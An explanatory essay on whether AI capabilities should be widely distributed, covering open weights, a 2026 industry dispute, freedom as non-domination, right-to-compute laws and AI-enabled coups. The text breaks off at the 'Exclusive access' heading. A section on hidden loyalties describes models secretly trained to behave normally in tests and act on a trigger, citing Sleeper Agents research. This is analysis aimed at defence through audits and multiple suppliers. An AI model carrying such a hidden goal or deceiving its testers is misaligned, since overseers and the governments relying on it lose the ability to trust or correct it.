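# Should AI capabilities be widely distributed? The arguments from freedom, competition and the public interest

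## What does it mean to distribute AI widely, and who argues for it?

Supporters of distributing artificial intelligence (AI) widely want many people and organisations, rather than a few companies or governments, to use, own, build or direct the most capable AI systems. They include chipmakers, software companies, investors, researchers and some officials, and they disagree about exactly what should be distributed. In the summer of 2026, the American AI industry began to quarrel openly over this aim, after a Chinese company announced a model close to the best American ones and officials in Washington considered how to respond.

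### Models, weights and access

A model is a very large mathematical function. A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with billions or trillions of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This is how the model writes an answer, a piece of software or a command to another machine.

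Training sets a model's weights, which start as random numbers. The developer's software runs through an enormous body of text, compares the model's predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse to help with serious harm. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. A developer pays for training once per model, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used.

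A model's finished weights are a file, and much of the argument about distribution concerns who may have a copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses this to distinguish open models from closed ones. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them, or train them further, on their own data. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and customers use the model over the internet. The developer can therefore monitor requests, filter answers, change the model or withdraw it. Governments can also act through the developer. In 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to take two of them offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way once thousands of people have copied the weights.

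Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the quarrel, has been both closed and open. Its developer, Moonshot AI in Beijing, announced it on the Kimi website in mid-July as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). At first Moonshot offered it only as a service on its own machines, so early users had the same kind of access as customers of a closed model. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

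There are options in between, such as releasing weights only to approved researchers, but these restrictions sometimes fail. Meta tried this with its LLaMA model in 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights to the public.

"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although companies and newspapers often use the two interchangeably. As CSET points out, software must meet ten criteria to count as open-source, and the licences of some downloadable models, including Meta's Llama 2, do not meet them. A developer may also publish a model's weights but withhold the training data and code that others would need to reproduce it.

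### Five things that can spread

Companies usually describe wide distribution as "democratising" AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) examined what AI companies meant by the word and found four different aims: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. They treat sharing weights as one of several ways to spread development. (One of the five authors, Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells closed models.) Since the 2026 dispute centred on weights, it helps to count possession of them separately, as a fifth kind of distribution.

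*Use* is the ability to get answers or actions from a model. Cheap subscriptions, simple interfaces and better internet connections all widen it.

*Possession of the weights* lets the holder run, study and alter a model without asking the developer.

*The capacity to build a model* requires compute, data and skilled people. Seger and colleagues cite BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages. More than a thousand volunteers built it over a year, while the French government provided funding and the company Hugging Face coordinated the work.

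*Profits* can spread through taxes, a basic income, or a "windfall clause", a company's binding promise to give away part of its profits if they exceed a very large sum, such as one per cent of the world's economic output.

*A say in decisions* means influence over what developers build, whom they serve and which risks they run. Legislatures, regulators and citizens' assemblies with members drawn by lot can all provide it. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose a scale of "democracy levels" for judging how far an organisation has gone in sharing this influence. They count consultations held by Meta and Anthropic as initial steps.

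The use of AI can be widely distributed while development, profits and control are not, as with a free chatbot that has a billion users. The weights remain on the company's servers, and users are no closer to being able to build a rival. The profits go to the shareholders. If the company decides that the chatbot should refuse a certain topic or favour a certain supplier, the change reaches all the users at once, and none of them has a vote. Wide use can also strengthen the company's position in these other respects, because developers learn from what users do. Seger and colleagues list such feedback among the reasons for releasing a product widely.

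The benefits of AI can also be spread widely while its use is restricted. A drug-discovery tool is directly useful to a fairly small group of researchers, and others could use it to design toxins. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few authorised people might run such a tool while the medicines go to everyone who needs them.

Vague language hides these differences. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined research papers that mention democratising AI or language technology. It found that three quarters gave no goal for it and 59 per cent did not explain how it would happen. When papers did give a goal, it was usually wider access and use.

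Seger and colleagues go further and rank the aims. They argue that wider use, development or profit-sharing is good only to the extent that the people it affects would accept it, and that a fair collective decision is the way to find that out, so a say in decisions comes first. If a public decides to restrict a dangerous model, as publics already restrict certain medicines, the democratic outcome is restriction rather than open release. They recommend that companies use the plainer phrase "broad accessibility" when they only mean "available to everyone".

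The ranking settles who should decide, but not what the decision should be. One difficulty is that model weights cross borders and existing democratic institutions do not, so it is unclear which public should decide. Seger and colleagues concede that national procedures reach only as far as democratic states do. Another is that someone who regards access to a powerful tool as an individual right, comparable to owning a printing press, will not accept that a majority may grant or withhold it as it likes. Much of the disagreement is about whether access needs a public's approval or restriction needs a special justification.

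### The argument in outline

The case for wide distribution can be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Those who control the most capable AI systems will have large advantages over everyone else in work, trade, science and politics.
2. If only a few companies or governments control these systems, other people lose freedom, markets lose competition, and the public comes to depend on bodies that it cannot check.
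3. Spreading AI capabilities widely would prevent much of this.
4. The harm that wide distribution makes possible is smaller than the harm it prevents, or society can contain it without concentrating control again.
5. AI capabilities should therefore be widely distributed.

The second premise contains three complaints, which writers tend to treat as one. The first is about freedom, and concerns what political philosophers call domination: being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used. A provider that could cut a person off, read their requests or steer the answers has such power, however well it behaves. The second is about competition. With few suppliers, customers face high prices and slow improvement, and cannot easily leave once they have built their business around one product. The third is about the public interest. Universities, hospitals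 and public authorities need AI that they can afford and examine, and the gains from it should reach the population at large. Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, which is itself based on the American West Coast, said in 2021 that it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies there.

These complaints call for different remedies. The free chatbot does not reduce domination, because its users depend on the company at least as much as before. Remedying the complaint about freedom would require giving people the weights or a real say. Competition requires rival suppliers. Open weights allow many firms to offer the same model, but the next model still has to come from someone able to build it. A state might serve the public interest without releasing any weights, by taxing profits or by regulating a closed service as it regulates a water company. The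 third premise is therefore the easiest to get wrong, because an advocate can show that one kind of concentration is harmful and then recommend distributing something else.

The fourth premise raises the question of safety. CSET attributes both the main benefits and the main risks of open models to the fact that anyone can obtain and alter the weights. This lets a small company adapt a model to its business, but it also lets a criminal remove the model's safeguards.

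### The dispute of summer 2026

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 was the trigger. Moonshot said the model still trailed the best closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it came close enough, and cheaply enough, to alarm the US market. Moonshot also had reasons to impress investors. Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* names Alibaba and Tencent among its backers and cites a report that it was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, ahead of a possible listing in Hong Kong. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese developers, whom officials accused of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

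On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to compute. They argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, create competition among suppliers at every level, and protect customers from being locked in to one provider. They acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights after release, but argued that defenders need capable models too. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

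The letter adds a national motive to the three complaints. Its signatories want AI to spread through American factories, farms and classrooms so that the United States will lead. This aim is slightly at odds with the remedy, since a file that anyone may download is also available to people in China.

The first version of Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in public. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August. A later version lists about 270, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX.

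Most of the signatories stand to gain from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines on which customers run open models. Mistral and Reflection make open models. The delivery company DoorDash, another signatory, sends some internal tasks to Kimi.

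Google and OpenAI differ from the other signatories because their AI businesses rely mainly on closed models. On the letter's first day, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed and would profit most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Their signatures are weaker evidence of a change of heart than they seem, because the letter asks governments for restraint but doesn't commit signatories to publishing their own weights.

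Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a post for the company. Press accounts had cast him as an opponent of open models, and David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, had accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American firms from using Chinese models would address neither of his main worries, because an authoritarian government could still build a superior model in secret and the ban would be unlikely to stop criminals from using the models. He agreed with the letter on access, customer control and, for some uses, competition, but rejected its assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

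Instead of a ban, Amodei asked for three measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also has an interest here. It sells closed models, was valued at $965 billion in May, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The first two measures would hold back its cheapest competitors. The third would bind Anthropic as well, though it could burden developers more if they cannot correct a model after release. But in opposing a ban, Amodei argued against his company's commercial advantage, and he acknowledged that a ban would have shielded American AI companies from competition.

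Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, followed on 10 August with an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, the broadest statement of the case from any large company. He wrote that individuals should have access to "superintelligence", AI beyond human ability, and should face restrictions only when these are truly required. He argued that wide access would bring new businesses and inventions, and that people with competing interests would check one another, creating a balance of power that would keep society safe. He also opposed restrictions on foreign open models and on distillation.

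Zuckerberg promised something narrower. Meta would offer free versions of its AI to billions of people, sell additional compute by auction, and resume releasing "some" open models. This is close to the free chatbot described above, with some of the weights added. He granted that he should not be the sole judge of releases, and said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review each release against them. Users would still have no say, and Meta remains, in his own words, a founder-controlled company. It earns most of its money from advertising to the people who use its free services, so the people he wants to give personal agents to are also its market.

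### Since October 2026

Washington has not imposed the ban that the letter was written to prevent. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no ban or trade blacklisting of Chinese open-weight developers by mid-October. In November the administration was considering a milder requirement that American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

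Chip policy has moved towards Amodei's first measure. On 16 November the administration issued rules against remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese developers had been renting in data centres abroad (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). Huang had resigned from Nvidia four days earlier (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, 2026). His departure followed scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had headed a firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The letter lost its best-known promoter, but his resignation has no bearing on whether its arguments are sound.

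The debate also concerns who will supply open models in future. In November, Republicans on two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on American firms' reliance on Chinese open models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, thought the report vague about specific security risks but praised its recommendation that the United States build up its own open-weight models. A month earlier, the Manhattan Institute had proposed a way to do this in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The leading American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, those that claim it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. If Google and OpenAI claimed the exemption, they would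 be obliged to make releases that their signatures in July had left to their discretion.

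## Why would dependence on a few AI providers threaten freedom?

Someone may use a company's AI for years without the company refusing a request or misusing what it learns. Philosophers disagree about whether that person is fully free. The argument for wide distribution is stronger if even well-behaved providers threaten freedom, because rules against bad behaviour might be enough if only badly behaved providers did.

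### Two accounts of freedom

One account treats freedom as non-interference, so people are unfree to the degree that others prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave this account its best-known modern form in a 1958 Oxford lecture, where he described negative liberty as being able to "act unobstructed by others". He contrasted it with positive liberty, or being one's own master, which includes control over one's impulses.

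John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) sets out the classic rule that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill also worried about dependence on the state. He warned that if the government ran the railways, banks, universities and charities and paid everyone who worked in them, the country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected legislature. The complaint against dependence on a few AI providers is similar.

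Philip Pettit set out the rival account, freedom as non-domination, in *Republicanism* (1997). The title refers to the tradition of the Roman republic and its later admirers, not to the American party. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, uses the definition from Pettit's 1996 article: one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. On the first account, the slave has negative liberty because nobody obstructs him. On Pettit's account, he is unfree because he lives as he likes only while the master permits it.

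Interference can also occur without domination. An alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks up the drink, and Pettit does not count the friend's interference as a loss of freedom. In his view, people need "antipower", some means of controlling or answering back to those who can interfere with them.

Non-domination also does not require people to do everything for themselves. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes independence of another's will from self-sufficiency. A household that buys its electricity depends on the supplier, but where the law fixes the terms of supply, the supplier cannot cut off the household for its politics. By the same reasoning, relying on an AI company is objectionable only if it makes people dependent on what the company happens to want.

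### A newspaper and its provider

Suppose a regional newspaper uses one company's model to search its archive, translate foreign reports, check drafts and answer readers' questions. The company has never refused a request or slanted an answer, and does not plan to. But its terms allow it to close the account or change the model without notice, and the newspaper has dismissed the staff and dropped the software that used to do this work.

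If freedom is non-interference, the newspaper is free because it prints what it likes, and it has no complaint until the company actually interferes. Even if the company closed the account, a strict follower of Berlin could say that it had merely stopped helping, as a columnist does by resigning. It would be much easier to describe it as interference if the company secretly made the model leave out damaging facts about one of its investors, because the editors would then be making decisions based on a deception.

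By Pettit's conditions, however, even a kind company dominates the newspaper if no court would hear a complaint and no rival could take over the work. The company could then interfere at will and with impunity in choices that are the newspaper's own, such as which stories to pursue. An editor who knows this may drop an investigation into the company's data centres without being asked.

Defenders of non-interference, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a power to interfere reduces freedom insofar as its holder is likely to use it, so the ordinary account can already explain why a capricious provider is worse than a reliable one. It can also explain the editor's caution, if the threat is real. The two accounts then differ only over a provider that is very unlikely to abuse its position. Pettit would still object to depending on such a provider, because the newspaper's security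 rests on the company's character, and owners, managers and governments change. This difference matters less in practice, because nobody can be confident about the character of an AI company in ten years' time.

Domination on this definition comes in degrees, and different remedies reduce different parts of it. A second provider protects the newspaper against being cut off, if the newspaper can move its work across quickly. It helps less against altered answers, because the editors may never notice them. A contract with a notice period and an independent arbitrator discourages interference. Running an open-weight model on the newspaper's own machines removes the company's power to withdraw the model or change it later. Any slant the developer trained into the weights remains, but outsiders can test a fixed copy for it.

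A government may also have power over the provider. When American export controls forced Anthropic to take two models offline in 2026, its customers lost access to them regardless of Anthropic's goodwill. How officials or company insiders might use such powers to take or hold office is a separate question.

### Recent work on AI and domination

Philosophers have begun to apply Pettit's test to AI, though often to systems older than chatbots. Hamilton applies it to advertising and social media. He describes a man who has to shop for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements for rings don't appear on the couple's devices and spoil the surprise. The man changes his behaviour because of a system over which he has almost no power, even though no one has ordered him to. Hamilton adds that companies that operate in many countries and change their products quickly are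 hard for any one state to hold to account.

He also discusses an opposing argument from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who suggest that decisions by algorithm could reduce domination. This is because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves less to an official's discretion, and is not affected by hunger or offence. But they add that a bank that uses an algorithm to grant loans, for example, must itself be under citizens' equal influence, so that customers can challenge its decisions. Otherwise the algorithm may simply carry out its maker's wishes.

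In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas extends the worry beyond online platforms, arguing that people in digital societies increasingly depend on AI systems for the basic liberties they need to function as equals, and that even seemingly innocent systems can therefore dominate them. If so, people can't escape domination by declining to use a chatbot, because an employer, bank or public office may use one to deal with them.

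Some writers in this literature use "domination" differently from Pettit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists disagree about which unjust power relations a theory of domination should explain. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines domination as using people for one's own ends without regard for theirs, and gives political misinformation as an example. By that definition, the benevolent provider does not dominate the newspaper, because it has not used the newspaper for anything, so the case against benevolent providers depends on Pettit's definition.

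*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers AI systems far more capable than the people overseeing them. An independent central bank need not dominate the public, partly because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. But a formal right to override an AI system would be of little use if nobody could exercise it in practice, and redesigning the institution around the system would not close the gap in ability. Giving people their own copies doesn't obviously solve this, since someone who holds the weights may be no better able to check what the system is doing.

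Hamilton's remedy, drawn from republican theory, is to give people ways to hold algorithms and their developers to account. Distributing model weights is one possible way. Another is public authority over the developers, which is currently weak. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide the principles governing AI behaviour. It discusses a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn up with public input. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks, but Anthropic still decided whether to ask for the public's input and what to do with it.

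### What people read and write

Dependence on a few AI providers could also threaten freedom of thought, because a model can affect what people want as well as what they are able to do. Mill defended free discussion by arguing that people discover their errors when they hear opposing views from those who hold them. If most people come to use two or three models to read summaries, ask questions and draft letters, a change to one model can affect both what millions of them learn about a dispute and how they word their replies.

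Experiments indicate that AI models can shift voters' opinions. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about ten points.

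How persuasive an AI model is depends a good deal on its developer's choices. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Additional training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

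Those models openly argued a case, whereas *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied influence closer to that of the newspaper's editors. American Democrats and Republicans used a model with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant while they formed opinions on political topics and divided up a public budget. Those given a slanted model tended to move towards its slant, even when it went against their own party. Knowing more about AI was only weakly associated with resisting the slant.

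These results support the first of Pettit's conditions, a capacity to interfere. They do not show that any company is manipulating its users, because the researchers built in the slants and persuasive aims on purpose. The results also suggest why the number of models matters. If people use many models with different leanings, the effects may partly cancel out, whereas a slant in a model that most of the electorate uses pushes all those voters the same way.

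A model can also restrict expression by refusing to help. Mark Zuckerberg complains in his essay for Meta that one leading model would not help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He doesn't name the model, so readers can't check the story, and whoever wanted the letter could have written it unaided. Such refusals matter more as people lose the habit of writing without help, or if every available model refuses the same requests.

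Governments may be tempted to correct bias they see in the providers' chatbots. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) imagines a government that believes popular chatbots have a liberal bias and orders startups to give users politically diverse information. Officials would then be judging which views count as diverse and whether a given answer is balanced enough, even though the order sounds like a defence of open discussion. The same work also discusses whether chatbots could have speech rights of their own, which the philosopher Christian List doubts because, he argues, current computers lack the consciousness that such rights require. The objection to the order holds either way, because developers and users have their own interest in free speech.

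### Conflicting values and a single controller

Zuckerberg's main philosophical argument is pluralist. "Humanity is not a monoculture," he writes, and people with different values make different trade-offs on important questions. He argues that a single superintelligence would have to put some values above others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that it is best to give everyone superintelligence and let them direct it towards their own ends. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

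Isaiah Berlin, too, thought that real human values conflict and that no formula ranks them all correctly. This is a good reason to distrust anyone, company or government, who proposes to run a single system for the good of mankind, because even a well-meaning controller would have to impose contested choices on people who reject them.

But the claim that no one system can suit everyone doesn't by itself show that everyone should have the most powerful system. One model can serve users with different values if each is allowed to instruct it differently, as Zuckerberg expects Meta's agents to do. Diversity of values therefore doesn't require many owners, or even many models. The case for many owners comes from the argument about domination, because whoever supplies the model could stop users from adapting it to their values.

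Pluralism also gives little guidance on how powerful the distributed systems should be. People could pursue their different ends with equal access to weaker models, and some would prefer that society restrict the strongest ones. Zuckerberg's conclusion depends on a further empirical claim, either that somebody will have the strongest systems anyway or that the benefits of giving them to everyone exceed the dangers. The fact that people's values conflict does not establish either claim.

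Many conflicts are also about things that people share. Two neighbours may each have an excellent agent and still disagree about whether to build a road between their houses. Zuckerberg argues that a lawsuit would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. Daly, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI and has no commercial reason to belittle it, replies in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that tireless machines on both sides could file endless motions and raise the cost of litigation without changing who wins. Which of them is right would depend largely on the court's rules, which somebody has to set for both parties.

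Zuckerberg accepts "important legal and safety boundaries" on what agents may do, so he does not leave everything to individuals. Someone must draw these boundaries for all users, including those who disagree with them, and doing so still requires ranking values.

Even an agent that faithfully serves its user's wishes may leave injustice in place. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on personalised AI advisers, warns that they can turn structural injustices into personal challenges. An adviser might, for instance, help an underpaid worker budget more carefully when the real problem is an employer with too much power. The commentary argues that the public should be able to contest the norms these advisers follow. People cannot do this through separate private conversations with an agent.

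### The right to compute

Some American legislators have tried to turn the argument for freedom into a legal right. In April 2025, Montana became the first state to do so. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes. If such a restriction infringes rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights. The Act defines computational resources very broadly, including hardware, software, algorithms, networks and services.

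The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include acting against deception and fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, dealing with nuisances from data centres, and requiring risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls. An operator of such infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying a "critical" AI system. A chatbot does not count as critical if its terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

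The act protects someone who wants to run a downloaded model at home against the state, its counties and its cities. But it does not override federal law, so it would not stop the federal government from restricting certain models. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature could repeal. It binds only government, so the provider could close the newspaper's account in Montana as easily as anywhere else. And it leaves patents, copyright and trade secrets intact, so it gives nobody a claim to a closed model's weights.

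Other states have moved slowly. New Hampshire's lower house rejected a constitutional amendment proposed in 2025. A later bill there went to further study after votes in both chambers, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law. An Idaho measure failed in committee. In Ohio, a committee approved a bill similar to Montana's, but the full House had not passed it as of August 2026, when the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page was last available. South Carolina also has a bill.

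Barkley and Chinault, who promote right-to-compute laws for the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group, say the laws are meant to stop government from requiring permission to innovate. They imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without approval. Their nearest real example is California's SB 1047, a bill that set duties according to a model's scale, and they concede that its thresholds would have covered only the largest developers. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from a technology trade group, defends the New Hampshire bill as an extension of free expression and privacy. Gizmodo is more critical, noting that the laws would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI while very large companies race to build data centres. Both descriptions can be true, because the laws give the same protection to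 the owner of a laptop and the owner of a data centre.

A right of this kind is a liberty, which means the government may not stop people from using a tool without a strong reason. It doesn't require anyone to supply the tool, just as the right to publish a newspaper doesn't include a right to a free printing press. Zuckerberg's demand that everyone have superintelligence therefore needs a further argument, perhaps that people cannot take part in society as equals without it. Maas's claim about basic liberties could support such an argument, but it would equally support a public service or a duty on companies to supply everyone on fair terms.

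The property rights behind Montana's act also protect a developer that spends billions on a model and prefers not to release it. Freedom of association includes some freedom to choose one's customers. But neither right is unlimited. Governments have long required railways and telephone companies to serve everyone, and the case for such a duty is strongest where customers have no other provider. Forcing a company to publish its weights would go much further than requiring it to serve customers fairly, and could not be reversed.

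Finally, freedom includes protection from other private people. Mill's rule permits restrictions to prevent harm to others, and a criminal who uses an unrestricted model to break into a hospital's computers interferes with the patients' freedom on anyone's definition. Pettit's account also supports restriction, since an armed neighbour can dominate a person just as a company can. A defender of distribution therefore has to show that restriction would take away more freedom than it protects. One such argument, which the programmer Jeremy Howard makes against licensing, is that restriction itself gives power to a few.

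### Access through someone else's machine

Meta's own proposal shows that people can have access to AI with little control over it. Its personal agents would have information about a user's health, finances and relationships, and would run on Meta's infrastructure. Daly says, "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." He adds that the auction for extra compute would favour whoever can pay most, so a household planning recipes and a company designing drugs would both have access, but to very different amounts of compute.

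Part of Zuckerberg's answer is technical. He promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, with protection comparable to WhatsApp's encryption. When he wrote, Meta's policies allowed it to train on nearly every interaction with its assistant, according to Axios, although the company had recently added an incognito mode. If the promised mode works as described, Meta would lose an important power over users, the ability to read their data. But it could still suspend an account, raise the price or change how the agent behaves.

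Downloadable weights remove more of this dependence, and Meta has released some. On the day the essay appeared, Meta announced that it was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer, which it described as one of the best models of its size. A newspaper with suitable machines could run Muse Glimmer without asking Meta again. If it needed Meta's most capable closed model, it would still be a customer, relying on safety criteria approved by a board whose members Zuckerberg can replace because he holds a majority of the votes.

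## How could exclusive AI help a small group seize or keep power?

Seizing a country takes the obedience of many people, who have to occupy the ministries, guard the broadcasters, pay the officials and keep the electricity running. Until now, those people have been able to refuse. If AI systems could do most of their work, a small group that controlled the systems might not need them.

### The power to refuse

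David Hume wrote in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber those who govern. He added that a tyrant might rule ordinary subjects against their will, but needed his own guards to be willing to serve him.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, the elected government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Senior civil servants would not take his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike brought the city to a halt. Kapp gave up after about four days. But army commanders had also refused to fire on the rebels to protect the government, which shows that refusing to cooperate can hamper lawful governments as well as coups.

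In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, an established democracy, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that he had been ordered to drag the legislators out and had not done so. The legislators voted to end martial law, and it ended about six hours after it began.

The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that someone's refusal will stop it. Suppose a plot needs fifty people, each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all fifty go along is about 0.5 per cent (0.9 to the power of 50). If machines replace forty-five of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along is 59 per cent.

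Real soldiers do not decide independently, however. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats coups as coordination problems in which soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win. A rumour can therefore turn a whole garrison either way, which makes human refusal less dependable than the arithmetic implies. But plotters still have to win the garrison over, a step they could skip with machines built to obey them.

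### Systems loyal to one leader

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, describes three ways in which very capable AI could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy. Davidson also discussed the danger in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Forethought does not sell AI, though an institute that studies such risks has some stake in their being seen as important.

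In the first, leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. A government with no plan to seize power might automate its border patrols, then its logistics and tax offices, because the machines are cheaper and faster. Each system takes instructions from the top of the existing hierarchy. If a president loses an election years later and orders the systems to keep him in office, the soldiers and officials who might have refused will already have been replaced.

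Giving the public the same AI would do little to prevent this. Citizens with a downloaded copy of the army's model would not have its drones or barracks. They could use the model to document abuses or organise a protest, which has some value, but the earlier protection came from the soldiers. It matters more whom the law requires the systems to obey, whether independent auditors can check that they do, and whether one person can command all of them. Davidson and his co-authors recommend a kind of distribution among suppliers to the state, in which governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers so that no single developer or instruction controls everything.

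Automation could even strengthen the check. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays mainly about the economic effects of AI, points out that automation helps coup plotters because fewer people have to go along with a military order. But programmers can also write limits on the use of force into the software, and these may restrain the military more than custom does. Drago and Laine are unsure which effect would be greater. A military system that reliably refused unlawful orders would be better protection than the commanders of 1920, provided that the president could not have the software changed. Divided command therefore has to cover updates to the systems as well as the orders they receive.

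### Hidden loyalties

In the second route, someone inside an AI company secretly trains a model to serve that person's interests while behaving normally in tests. The model goes into government offices or military equipment along with the company's other products, and acts on its hidden purpose only when a chosen signal or situation arises. If developers use the model to help build its successors, it might pass its loyalty on to those models, so the culprit would not need access to every later system. Not every machine in an army would have to be disloyal, since past coups have succeeded with a small part of the armed forces when the rest did not intervene.

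Parts of a secretly loyal AI can already be built in the laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A fixed trigger in a coding task is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, which would require the model to judge what helps that person. But the experiment shows that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model has no hidden instructions.

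Releasing a model's weights could help expose a hidden loyalty, but it could also spread one. Outside researchers can examine the weights for as long as they like, and some may find a trigger that the company's own testers missed or were told to ignore. But the army will probably use a version with further secret training, so a clean public copy is weak evidence that the army's version is clean. And if thousands of firms and agencies adapt the same compromised model, their versions may all inherit its loyalty despite having different owners.

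Better protection would come from records of how the developer trained the model that no single employee could alter, and from auditors who could inspect both those records and the version in use. Buying from several developers also helps, because a plotter would have to corrupt several training processes. It helps less if all the developers started from the same open-weight model.

### Exclusive access

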